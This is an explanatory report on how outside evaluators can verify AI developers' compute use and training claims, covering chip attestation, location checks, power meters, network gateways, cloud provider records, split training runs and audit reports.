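A state may also distrust a chip's manufacturer. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya proposes that each side in a treaty treat any chip it did not make as untrusted, even after an inspection. He cites a demonstration in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. The layout stayed the same, so the change was nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. He also notes that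 nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

### The cryptographic warnings of December 2026

Attestation depends on signatures that nobody can forge without the key, so news of broken cryptography could matter to an evaluator. Two developments at the turn of December 2026 raised the question of whether it does.

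On November 30, Anthropic published four papers that included a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. One of the standards, ML-DSA, is for digital signatures. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that a review group of 21 independent cryptographers found that, at the sizes used in the standards, the new attack would take far more computing power than the best known attacks, which are already impractical. NIST (2026), the US agency that issued the standards, remains confident in them.

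Two days later, three US government bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They said the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. It was unclear whether the joint warning referred to Anthropic's work. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA also told operators of classified and military networks to remove several unapproved methods, including some widely used to sign software. The guidance does not describe those methods as broken.

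None of this gives an operator a known way to forge an attestation report today. According to Nvidia's published descriptions, the H100 has an elliptic-curve signing key, an older kind than ML-DSA. A large enough quantum computer could work out such a key from its public counterpart, but no such computer exists.

In the longer term, an operator may be unable to replace a key that the maker fixed in the chip. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the NSA singles out firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, the protected components that attestation relies on, as difficult or impossible to update after purchase. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1, 2027. Commercial AI clusters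 are under no such rule, and a chip bought in 2026 may keep its original key until its owner scraps it.

An evaluator can easily reduce the risk of later forgery by recording a dated fingerprint of each attestation report when it arrives. Someone who learned to forge signatures in 2035 could still produce a false report about a 2026 training run, but could not make it match the fingerprint recorded in 2026.

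### Checking location by signal delay

A chip that can sign messages can also help prove where it is. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number and measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so the greatest possible distance is:

distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. The chip is therefore not in Shenzhen, in southern China. Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 km from Singapore, and a signal needs at least 26 milliseconds to get there and back.

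The real distance is usually well below the limit, because cables bend, routers add delays and the chip takes time to sign. A chip 300 km away might also take 10 milliseconds to reply. Evaluators can tighten the limit by placing servers close to the declared sites, or by using several servers and finding where their circles overlap. Even so, a radius of 1,000 km around Singapore covers parts of Malaysia and Indonesia, so the check may not be enough to determine which country's law applies.

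An operator can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so the check can show that the chip is close to a server but not that it is far from one. To show that a chip is outside China, the evaluator has to show that it is close to a server somewhere else.

The result also depends on the chip's key staying secret. If an operator has extracted the key, a computer in Singapore can answer for a chip in Shenzhen, and the response time will match that of a chip in Singapore.

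In December 2025, Nvidia described optional software that customers could install to verify their chips' location, partly by measuring delays in communication with Nvidia's servers. In November 2026, it announced that it would require checks for some overseas cloud providers. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location verification on advanced chips before export.

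Location checks are most useful to an evaluator of training claims as a running inventory. If 67,000 chips respond from a declared site in March and only 60,000 do in June, the evaluator knows to ask about the other 7,000, which may have failed or may be training something in another building.

### Power sensors

An evaluator can avoid relying on a chip's own reports by measuring the chip from outside. The simplest signal to measure is electricity use, since every operation takes energy. The evaluator can own the meter on the power cable, and the meter's readings do not pass through the operator's chips or software.

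The weakness of this method is that the energy used per operation varies. Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy use of Nvidia A100 chips, a design from 2020, while they multiplied large tables of numbers. The least efficient way of performing an operation used about 25 times as much energy as the most efficient. The number format accounted for most of the difference, and the values being multiplied changed energy use by almost a factor of two. A meter shows only the total, which could come from a few operations that each use a lot of energy or many that each use little.

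Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden work a dishonest operator could fit into that uncertainty. They assumed a perfect meter and assumed that the evaluator had confirmed the declared work by some other method, such as re-execution. They express the answer as a share of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared number format. If the results also held for the 67,000 chips in the earlier 90-day example, the amounts would be:

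| What the evaluator can establish | Hidden work that remains possible | In the 90-day example |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy, the declared work and its 16-bit format | Up to 1.16 | 6.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
| The same, and that any hidden work is also in 16-bit format | Up to 0.66 | 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| The most additional checks they considered | Up to 0.059 | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

The first share can exceed one because the hidden work may use the faster 8-bit format. In the worst case, the declared work takes 42 percent of the chip's time, and the hidden work runs at double speed in the other 58 percent.

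These figures are upper bounds because they assume that every unknown quantity takes the value that most helps the cheater, which may not be possible all at once. The researchers also constructed a schedule that used the same energy as honest work and hid at least 0.41, so the true worst case for this chip is between 0.41 and 1.16.

Power readings alone are therefore poor evidence of the size of a training run. Even the tightest upper limit on compute they could provide would not rule out the missing 3 × 10^25 FLOP in the compute account. A meter is more useful for detecting activity on a cluster that the operator reports as idle, because a job running at full speed would noticeably increase the power draw.

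The measurements are also limited because Kimpson and colleagues read the chip's built-in energy counter instead of an external meter, and the computing service they used did not let them fix the chip's clock speed. The work has not yet been extended to whole clusters or external meters. Baker and colleagues had proposed combining such sensors with partial re-execution. The result for the tightest case supports that choice, since most of the improvement comes from the other checks.

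### Recording everything that leaves a cluster

Several designs from 2026 control what data can leave the building instead of measuring what the chips do. A hidden training run is of little use to a developer who can't get the model or its answers out, so the evaluator puts a recording device on every cable and asks the operator to explain the traffic.

The basic component is a network tap, an ordinary device that copies the data passing along a cable. On an optical cable, it can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together so that some of the light enters each. Cankaya notes that Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, used 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp its exchange's traffic. Building a tap that neither side can abuse is harder, because the operator must not be able to slip messages past it and the evaluator must not be able to use it to steal the model.

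*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which Cankaya co-wrote, specifies a gateway that every packet of data entering or leaving the data centre must pass through. The gateway first overwrites the parts of the packet's header that software can normally fill with arbitrary numbers, because an operator could use them to carry hidden messages. To make the replacement numbers random, each side commits to a secret number, then both reveal their numbers and combine them, so neither can steer the result. The gateway then fingerprints the contents of the packets and sends only the fingerprints to the evaluator. A splitter on the outgoing cable gives the operator a copy, so the operator can check that nothing else is leaving.

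In Cankaya's working paper, these fingerprints serve as the commitments for re-execution. The operator keeps the original traffic and a list of what each stretch contains. When the evaluator challenges a stretch, isolated machines inside the data centre repeat the computation behind it and check whether that computation complied with the rules. The machines release a verdict only if they agree, and both sides can see the verdict.

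Cankaya proposes a possible solution to the problem of finding a neutral cluster for re-execution: use at least three small clusters with different hardware and software, one trusted by the operator, one by the evaluator and one by a third party. Nobody has to trust all of them. Even the fast chips inside each cluster can be untrusted, because a simpler machine gives them the inputs but not the operator's claimed answer, so a sabotaged chip could not return that answer without doing the calculation.

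#### Limiting unexplained output

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* adds a way to measure how much hidden information could still get out. All traffic passes through the evaluator's "interlock", which records commitments to the encrypted data. The evaluator then picks an output at random, and the operator has to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well. A better prediction leaves less room in the output for a hidden message.

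Suppose a cluster generates a million tokens per second for customers. If the repeated computation gives each recorded token a probability of 99.9 percent, each token can carry only about 0.0014 bits of hidden information. That is about 1.4 gigabytes over 90 days, less than a thousandth of the 2 terabytes of weights in the earlier example. But if the computation gives each token a probability of only 50 percent, each can carry a full bit, and almost half of the weights could be leaked in the same period.

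The limit therefore depends on repeating the computation almost exactly. Cankaya argues that evaluators can do this on different hardware if the operator records a few details, including the chip model, the software versions and how many requests the chips processed together. He has demonstrated exact repetition for a 4-billion-parameter model generating answers, but not for training.

Even a low limit on unexplained output can let some useful results out, because a short text, such as the answer to one important question, fits into a few kilobytes. The limit is most effective against someone trying to move a whole model or secretly serve many customers.

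#### Training runs and prototypes

These designs suit clusters that serve customers better than clusters that train models. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* assumes customer traffic, and its gateway does not record traffic between chips inside the data centre. Cankaya would divide a customer-serving cluster into groups of a few hundred chips and tap the cables around each group. Training chips exchange far more data, so he would either treat the entire training cluster as one group or tap the much faster links between its chips. Engineers do not yet know whether simple splitters work at those speeds.

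An evaluator who monitors what crosses a boundary around the whole cluster could still find evidence of an undeclared training run. The finished weights have to leave unless the developer uses the model only inside the boundary, and the developer would find it hard to explain an outgoing 2-terabyte file that matches no declared run. An undeclared model that stayed inside would be harder to notice, though the evaluator could look for signs of it in the answers the cluster sends out.

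None of the three designs had been built when they were published. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration gateway in a few months and that the parts would cost comparatively little. The paper on unexplained output sketches a plan for a prototype. The nearest existing device is a modified network switch that researchers at Rice University used to erase hidden messages from packet headers. Cankaya wants the same function in fixed circuits, with no software to attack, but nobody has built that yet. He presents his architecture as a working draft and asks security experts to find its mistakes.

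A further check would test whether a cluster's memory holds a secret model. The evaluator fills the memory with random data, then requests randomly chosen pieces of it within a strict time limit. If the operator has kept a secret model there, the random data will not fit. Cankaya estimates that this would interrupt a group of servers for tens of minutes, or for hours if the check included their solid-state drives. The engineering firm Amodo Design has run early experiments. But Cankaya knows of no demonstration that timing over a network can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's. An evaluator would need to make that distinction to rule out the operator storing some of the data on another server.

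### Sealed enclosures and flexible hardware guarantees

Other proposals would address the weakness of built-in features by making the hardware harder to open. In 2025, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs. A FlexHEG combines a "guarantee processor", which monitors how an AI chip is working, with a secure enclosure that protects the chip and the processor from tampering. The design would be open source so that anyone could examine it, and the parties could update its rules as their agreements changed.

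If a law or treaty limited training to 10^26 operations, the guarantee processors in a cluster could in principle keep a joint count and block further training once it reached the limit. They could also confirm, without revealing the model, that a developer had run a required safety test. Because each processor would stay with its chip, the evaluator would not need to find the building first. This would help with undeclared clusters, which network taps cannot detect.

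The drawback is that everyone has to trust the guarantee processor and its enclosure. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* cites a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, who concluded that no single technique for checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Cankaya considers tamper-evident seals a useful extra layer, but thinks full protection against such an adversary is unlikely in the near future without guards or cameras.

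New AI hardware takes years to develop, so FlexHEGs would also be slow to reach the market, and older chips would remain in use. A cluster of 67,000 chips that is already running would need add-on devices instead. The choice is partly between a better long-term design and one that evaluators could install sooner. Cankaya aims for equipment that would take weeks or months to deploy and cost less than 10 percent of what the monitored hardware costs, ideally less than 1 percent.

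### Why people still have to visit

Near-term designs for monitoring hardware still require inspection. A tap records only the traffic on its own cable, so somebody has to check that there are no untapped cables, that the installer connected the devices properly, and that nobody has moved them since.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* assumes a physically monitored site and leaves the monitoring to others. Cankaya makes physical security a prerequisite and describes what it would involve between rival states:

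- **Continuous monitoring:** the outer perimeter, who enters or leaves and which devices they touch, the cables of the evaluator's devices, and any suspicious radio signals or sounds from the servers.
- **Occasional inspection of random samples:** the optical components that direct the data, the sensors, the seals, and the origin of each device. Inspectors might take a component to a laboratory at short notice.

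The radio and sound sensors are needed because a server can leak data without a cable. Cankaya thinks evaluators should try to keep such leaks below a few kilobits per second rather than eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, sending out 2 terabytes of weights would take about 500 years. A person could carry them out on a hard drive in an afternoon, so controlling physical access matters as much as monitoring the cables.

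This arrangement requires a great deal of physical presence. Cankaya allows for vetted guards from diverse backgrounds, so a treaty site might have more outsiders in the building than a site with an annual inspection. But the arrangement reduces routine work, because once the equipment is in place, the evaluator can examine thousands of samples remotely and inspectors can concentrate on the equipment instead of the computations.

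Checking a company that volunteers requires much less. An evaluator concerned about bookkeeping errors might install power meters and a few taps in one visit, photograph the wiring, and return only if the readings didn't match the developer's records. If the chips already support attestation, it requires no installation visit, but it then relies entirely on the operator's physical security.

| Method | What it can help establish | What it needs at the site | Readiness in December 2026 |
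|---|---|---|---|
| Chip attestation | The chip's identity and the software it started with | Protection from an operator who tampers with the server | In commercial chips, without a count of operations |
| Location by signal delay | The chip's greatest distance from a known server | A signing key that nobody has extracted | Software announced by Nvidia |
| Power sensors | Whether chips are busy, and a loose ceiling on hidden work | Meters that the evaluator installs and protects | Measurements on A100 chips, with the chip's own counter |
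| Traffic gateways | Which data entered and left the cluster | Control of every cable and of the perimeter | Detailed specification |
| Limits on unexplained output | How much undeclared work could have left | The same, plus secure machines for repeating computations | Architecture, with a prototype planned |
| FlexHEGs | Compliance with rules that the chip itself enforces | Enclosures that resist tampering | Proposal that would need new hardware |

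Evaluators also need to visit when something goes wrong. A fingerprint mismatch may result from cheating, a random hardware fault or a bug in the checking software, and the mismatch does not show which. Cankaya warns that a cheater could blame a malfunction, while an evaluator who treated every fault as a violation would soon wreck the agreement. He recommends testing the system beforehand to learn its typical false alarms, and agreeing on a series of increasingly intrusive steps for investigating the rest. If a tap stops sending data for an hour, the evaluator can request the maintenance log remotely, but may have to send someone to inspect the cable.

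## Hosted and cloud compute

If a monitoring device fails in a rented data centre, the developer usually can't send anyone in to inspect it, because other companies own the building and the machines. Those companies also hold much of the evidence about what the machines did, so an evaluator needs to know which company has which records and what each would lose by handing them over.

Evidence of a developer's compute can be scattered across providers. To check Anthropic's total compute in 2026, for example, an evaluator would need records from at least four. Anthropic leased all of Colossus 1 from SpaceX in May while pursuing large deals with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. The SpaceX contract is worth up to $84.5 billion and Anthropic can end it with 90 days' notice, according to IT之家's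 *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), which relays a Reuters report on Anthropic's stock-market filing.

### Who holds which evidence

Contracts differ, but the evidence usually divides like this:

| Party | What it can see | What it may disclose | What it gains by staying silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its code, data and job logs, and the full list of its providers | Nearly anything about its own work, but often not the provider's prices or site plans | A lower declared total, and its trade secrets |
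| Cloud provider | Who the customer is, which chips it had and for how long, and some power and network readings | What the contract allows or the law requires | The customer's continued business |
| Building owner | Electricity used by each hall, deliveries, visitors, and cables between rooms | Little without the tenant's consent | Rent, and a reputation for discretion |
| Chip maker | Sales to its direct buyers, and any chips that report back to it | Totals in its accounts, and more if export rules require it | Further sales |

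One company can fill several of these roles. SpaceX owns both the building and the chips at Colossus 1. Google designs chips, owns data centres, rents out machines and trains its own models, so evaluators have no outside provider to ask about a Google model trained on Google's machines.

Most of the obstacles to disclosure protect the developer, so the developer can remove them. It can instruct each provider in writing to send the developer's usage records directly to the evaluator. Financial auditors similarly ask a company's bank to confirm a balance directly, because the company could alter a statement it passed on itself. If a developer refuses to give this instruction, the refusal is useful information for the evaluator.

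### Shared machines, whole servers and leased sites

What a provider knows also depends on what it rents out.

With shared virtual machines, the provider's software divides each physical server among several customers. That software runs beneath the customers' programs, so the provider can record which chips each customer had minute by minute, and often how busy the chips were. Electricity use is harder to attribute to one customer because several may share a server or a power circuit.

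A customer that rents whole servers normally installs its own operating system. The provider can then no longer observe the server from below the operating system, although it can still measure each server's power draw and the traffic on its network cable. Readings from inside the chips may reach the provider only through software that the customer controls.

At a leased site, one customer takes all the capacity, so the evaluator doesn't have to divide the electricity bill and the outside network lines between tenants. But the owner may know very little about individual jobs, especially if the tenant runs the scheduler. Some owners operate the machines and others supply only the building, power and cooling, so the evaluator has to read the contract to find out who keeps the logs.

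### What a provider can infer about a job

Lennart Heim, Tim Fist and their co-authors made the main case for using providers as witnesses in 2024. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, compared providers' privacy policies and interviewed six commercial providers to find out what they already collected:

| Information | Do providers collect it? | Can the customer distort it? |
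|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Often |
| Chips rented and hours used | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | Yes, probably at some cost in speed |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Yes, probably at some cost in speed |
| Code, training data and settings | No | Not applicable |

The billing records are the most reliable and give an upper limit on compute, which is what the rented chips could have done in the time available. Heim and colleagues call this the customer's compute budget. The limit is often too high to be useful. If each of the 220,000 chips at Colossus 1 has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40 percent utilisation, the whole site could perform 10^26 operations in about 13 days. The rental record alone therefore could not rule out a training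 run above California's threshold in any month of the lease.

A flat fee is even less informative. SpaceX's filing, as IT之家 reports it, gives a price of $1.25 billion a month for capacity at both Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) gives the same figure as the rent for Colossus 1. Because the payment may cover both sites, an evaluator can't use it to work out the number of chips at either one, and should ask for the delivery schedule instead.

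To narrow the limit, the provider has to work out what kind of job was running. Heim and colleagues expected a large training run to keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular bursts of traffic between servers and little outside traffic. A service that answers customers' questions has a more uneven load and constant outside traffic. They cited earlier research in which software told AI jobs apart with 95 percent accuracy, but warned that the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few types of machine. They also thought a 5 percent error rate might be too high for reports to a regulator.

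Rahman and Tajdari (2026) later got better results in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They took nine readings a second from Nvidia chips, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models and trained a program to classify each 30-second stretch as training or other work. The program was right 98.2 percent of the time without access to code or data. It mislabelled about 3 percent of the other work as training.

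They also disguised some training jobs as other work. The program detected at least 99.6 percent of disguised training that ran on several chips at once, even when it had not encountered that kind of disguise before. It detected only 43 to 87 percent of single-chip jobs whose designers had studied an earlier version of the program.

These results are encouraging for a provider that wants to check a customer's description of a job. However, the tests used machines with at most eight chips, and their categories of ordinary training did not include reinforcement learning, in which the model spends much of its time writing answers. Rahman and Tajdari also stress that the accuracy holds only if nobody can falsify the readings. That assumption is reasonable where the provider controls the software underneath the customer's job, but weak where the customer rents whole servers. Scher and Thiergart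 doubted in 2024 that power use and similar readings would be enough to classify jobs if a state were trying to mislead the evaluator.

Even with a perfect classifier, a provider might learn that 15,000 chips spent 90 days on training but not how many models they trained or what data they used.

An evaluator also cannot safely assume that the provider monitored the run. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that providers generally say they do not monitor their customers' jobs, although they have the technical means. An evaluator who asks about a run six months after it ended may find that the provider kept only the invoices. Anthropic's 90-day notice period shows how quickly a relationship between provider and customer could end, so before the run starts, the evaluator should settle how long the provider will keep its logs.

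### Encryption that hides the job from the provider

Many customers do not want their provider to be able to read their work, and chip makers have built features to prevent it. In "confidential computing", the processor keeps the customer's code and data encrypted in memory and decrypts them only inside a protected area, so an employee of the provider who copied the memory could not read it. Nvidia's H100 also turns off its detailed performance counters in this mode, because they could reveal something about the customer's work.

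This is good security, and developers have good reason to want it for model weights worth billions of dollars. But it limits what a provider can verify for an evaluator. The provider still knows the number of chips, the hours, the power drawn and the amount of network traffic, but it knows less than before about what the chips were doing.

In exchange, the customer can prove facts about its own jobs. Heim and colleagues suggest that a developer could use the protected area to show that it ran a particular safety test, or that it did or did not train on a particular dataset, without revealing anything else. When they wrote, nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use. The developer would also choose which jobs to provide proof for, whereas a provider's observations cover every job on its machines. Evaluators therefore depend more on billing records to notice undeclared jobs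 when a provider relies more on encryption to protect its customers.

Chip attestation is stronger in a rented data centre than in the developer's own because the provider's staff, rather than the developer's, have physical access to the signing keys, and they have little reason to forge a report for an unrelated customer. This advantage disappears if the two companies collude.

### Customer-identity rules

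A provider's records are little help in adding up a developer's compute unless the provider knows who the customer is, because a developer may rent through a subsidiary, a reseller or a shell company.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that companies renting out large amounts of compute be required to check who their customers are, as banks are. Each provider would have to notice when one customer was using several accounts, and providers would share information to spot a customer buying from several of them. The Biden administration adopted part of the idea in an executive order in October 2023, and in early 2024 the Commerce Department proposed rules requiring American providers to identify their foreign customers and report large training runs. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

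As of June 2026, cloud providers in the United States had no binding duty to verify their customers or share customer information with the government, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). Providers probably know their largest customers, but CNAS considers this informal awareness a poor substitute for structured checks. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would let the government treat remote use of a chip as an export, and providers could then have to verify both the buyer and the end user. Tan wrote in May that the House had passed the bill.

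The bill and the Commerce Department's interim rule of November 2026 are about foreign access to American chips, so they would do little to help an evaluator check an American developer. Tan gives two examples of the rentals in question, both legal when he wrote. One Chinese start-up used about 2,300 advanced Nvidia chips in Indonesia, and a $1.2 billion deal gave Tencent access to 15,000 in Japan. The Indonesian rental was far too small to train a leading model from scratch, but one the size of Tencent's could supply a substantial part of the compute for a large run.

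### A run split across three hosts

Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on 40,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, at 40 percent utilisation. The developer rents whole servers from provider A and virtual machines from provider B, and leases an entire third site.

| Host | Chips | Chip-hours | Operations | What the host can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 15,000 | 32 million | 4.7 × 10^25 | Server hours, power, and traffic on each server's cable |
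| Provider B | 10,000 | 22 million | 3.1 × 10^25 | Chip-hours, and perhaps how busy the chips were |
| Leased site | 15,000 | 32 million | 4.7 × 10^25 | The site's electricity and its outside network lines |
| Total | 40,000 | 86 million | 1.2 × 10^26 | Nobody but the developer has all three records |

The run exceeds the 10^26 threshold in California and New York, yet each host could truthfully say that its own share was below it. Even at 60 percent utilisation, the largest share would be 7 × 10^25. But each of the three shares exceeds the European threshold of 10^25.

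Heim and colleagues thought such splitting would be hard in practice, because a developer whose new model needs ten times the threshold would have to find more than ten providers, each with a very large cluster to spare. This argument holds for models far above the threshold, but a model just above it needs only two providers. A developer may also split a run without intending to avoid the law, simply by renting whatever compute is available.

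How visible the split is depends on whether the three hosts work at the same time. If they do, they must keep exchanging updates to the model. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives the example of INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, whose sites synchronised once every 38 minutes. A site that sent out 2 terabytes of weights every 38 minutes would send almost 7 petabytes in 90 days. A service producing a million tokens per second would send only about 30 terabytes in the same time, so the difference should be obvious to anyone who measures the traffic.

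A training run split across hosts is much harder to notice when the hosts work one after another than when they work at the same time. The developer can download a checkpoint from provider A at the end of a month and upload it to provider B, and the transfer looks ordinary because customers routinely move large files. The evaluator has to link the jobs at the two providers through the customer's identity and the dates.

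#### Adding up the parts

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way for providers to work together to detect large training runs that have been split into smaller jobs. Each provider compares every job with three limits: its total operations, its operations per second, and the speed of the connections between its servers. A job above all three limits counts as training, and a job above only one or two counts as possible training. Because small jobs may be parts of a larger one, providers flag jobs well below the legal threshold, perhaps from 10^24 operations if the threshold is 10^26. A central body then adds up the operations of a customer's flagged jobs if they run one after another, or if they run at the same time and exchange data.

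Every part of the example is at least 30 times that lower limit, so all three hosts would flag it. Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is probably feasible, and their reasoning is persuasive if their assumptions hold. These include fewer than ten providers capable of frontier training, reliable checks on customers' identities, and an agreement to share reports. The method would fail if developers learned to train the parts of a model almost independently and combine them at the end. Nobody has yet tried it on real providers' records.

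No such central body exists, so for now an evaluator has to add up the parts. The developer's cooperation makes this manageable:

1. The developer lists every host it used during the period, including those it paid through subsidiaries and resellers.
2. The evaluator compares the list with the developer's payments to suppliers and with any public filings.
3. Each host sends its chip-hours directly to the evaluator, for the whole corporate group.
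4. The evaluator checks where the large flows of data went. If provider B's records show petabytes going to an address that belongs to none of the listed hosts, there may be a fourth.

Public filings are better evidence that a host exists than of what it supplied. SpaceX's and Anthropic's filings record the same contract with the same notice period, so two companies with separate legal duties to investors have confirmed the relationship. But SpaceX's filing implies payments of at least $42.5 billion from Anthropic, while Anthropic's gives a maximum of $84.5 billion, and neither figure measures how many operations the chips performed.

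Anthropic said it would use Colossus 1 mainly to relieve shortages in its paid services, so nothing suggests that the site is part of a split training run. Joining sites can also be difficult. Constantin, citing Bloomberg, reports that SpaceX had trouble with signal delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres.

To check Anthropic's claims about such a site independently, an evaluator could ask the owner to restrict the site's network. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the more promising ways to separate training from other work. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but an outside connection with only enough bandwidth for text. The group can answer customers' questions efficiently but can't usefully join a larger training run. They think this would require only minor modifications to existing equipment, though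 someone would have to visit the site to confirm the change.

### Relying on the provider's audit reports

Large providers hire their own auditors instead of letting every customer's auditor inspect their data centres. They give customers the results, most often as a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate.

A SOC 2 report contains an independent accountant's opinion on a service company's controls, under standards set by the American accounting profession. It always covers security, and the company can choose to add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of its processing. For a Type 1 report, the accountant assesses whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, usually several months. For ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, a certification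 body examines how the company identifies and handles its risks, and issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

Suppose provider B sends the evaluator a record of 22 million chip-hours. A Type 2 report might show that only a few employees could alter the usage database, that the system logged every alteration, and that the auditor tested a sample of those controls and found no failures. That would make the record more credible, because a developer would have had trouble persuading an employee to change it.

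But the auditor didn't check the 22 million. Neither kind of audit examines what a particular customer ran, how much compute it used or whether it told the truth about its model. An ISO certificate alone contains even less, because it states the scope of the audit without describing the tests. The provider also pays for both audits and largely decides what they include. Before relying on a report, the evaluator should find out:

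- whether it covers the data centre and the service that the developer used, since a newly built site may not be in it yet;
- whether the audit period includes the whole training run;
- whether it leaves out subcontractors, as many SOC 2 reports do, in which case the building owner needs a report of its own;
- whether the auditor found any failures in the controls over logs, billing or physical access.

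The evaluator can also request a check of the claim itself through an agreed-upon procedures engagement, in which the parties write down specific steps and an accountant reports the results without giving a general opinion. The accountant could count the servers assigned to the developer on a given day, match their serial numbers to the usage database, and recalculate the chip-hours. If the accountant already audits the provider, no new outsider has to enter the building.

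### Entering somebody else's building

A developer can invite an evaluator into its own offices, but it can't admit one to a provider's data centre unless it has the right to. At Colossus 1, the decision to admit an evaluator would ordinarily be SpaceX's, even if Anthropic has promised access. In a shared data centre, the provider also has duties to its other customers, and a visitor who walks past their machines could learn something about those customers or do damage. Where the provider rents its space, the building owner may have to agree too. Many cloud contracts therefore offer audit reports in place of visits.

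The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires a bank that relies on a technology provider for critical functions to have a contract giving the bank, its chosen auditor and its regulator rights of access and inspection. Providers accepted such terms because banks could not legally buy from them otherwise. AI developers have no comparable duty, so an evaluator's right of entry depends on what the developer negotiated with its cloud provider.

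The best time to negotiate access for an evaluator is before the developer signs the lease, when the owner still wants the business. A developer that leases a whole site has more bargaining power than one that rents a few hundred servers, and the owner has no other tenants there to protect. An evaluator who arrives after the lease is signed may have to settle for a live video tour directed by the owner, or for the accountant's count.

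### How far to trust the provider

A cloud provider could serve as a check on the developer because it keeps its own usage records to bill for every hour, and the customer can't edit them. Heim and colleagues compare providers to banks, which already keep records and verify identities on behalf of regulators. Few providers are large enough for frontier training, so an evaluator or regulator would have only a handful to deal with.

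That case is weaker when the provider has a stake in the developer. Heim and colleagues point to the financial ties between Microsoft and OpenAI and between Amazon and Anthropic, and warn of unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting, since provider and developer both gain from fast progress. They recommend extra outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and rules to keep the two companies sufficiently independent. A provider with no stake in its customer can have a similar motive if the customer is large enough. SpaceX, for example, has reason not to upset a customer that pays it $1.25 billion a month and can leave with three months' notice.

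SpaceX is also a competitor. It trains its own model, Grok, at Colossus 2, and Musk called Anthropic "evil" earlier in the year, according to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure*. A competitor has less reason to cover for a developer, but it may exaggerate a problem, and it has an interest in learning how its rival trains models. Anthropic could reasonably refuse any monitoring that let SpaceX's staff see more than they do now. The evaluator could reduce that risk by receiving the readings directly and telling SpaceX only whether they matched.

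An evaluator can account for these interests by considering which answer each one favors. If Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, confirmed that Anthropic used no more compute than it declared, the evaluator should want the underlying records, because an investor would prefer that answer. If Amazon reported more chip-hours than Anthropic had declared, the evaluator should take the discrepancy seriously at once, because the report would go against Amazon's interest. SpaceX's rental income and its rivalry with Anthropic give it opposing incentives, so its meter readings are better evidence than its statements in either case.

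## Reviews of data handling and safety practices inside companies

A cloud provider can confirm how many chips a developer rented, but it usually can't tell how the developer chose its training data or whether the developer ran the safety tests it promised. The evidence for both is in the developer's files and in what its staff know. In 2026, several companies let outside evaluators examine some of this evidence.

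METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, carried out most of these reviews. It runs on donations and accepts no payment for the work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, but AI companies give it free access to their models.

### Documents and remote tests

In February 2026, Anthropic issued a risk report with a section on the automation of its own research. METR reviewed that section from documents and, on May 8, published its judgment that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Much of the criticism concerned a survey of how people used Anthropic's model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

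METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the section relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and monitoring. METR had seen some of this evidence through other projects, but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. An evaluator can find a weak argument through this kind of review without a site visit, but finding evidence that the company has never mentioned is much harder.

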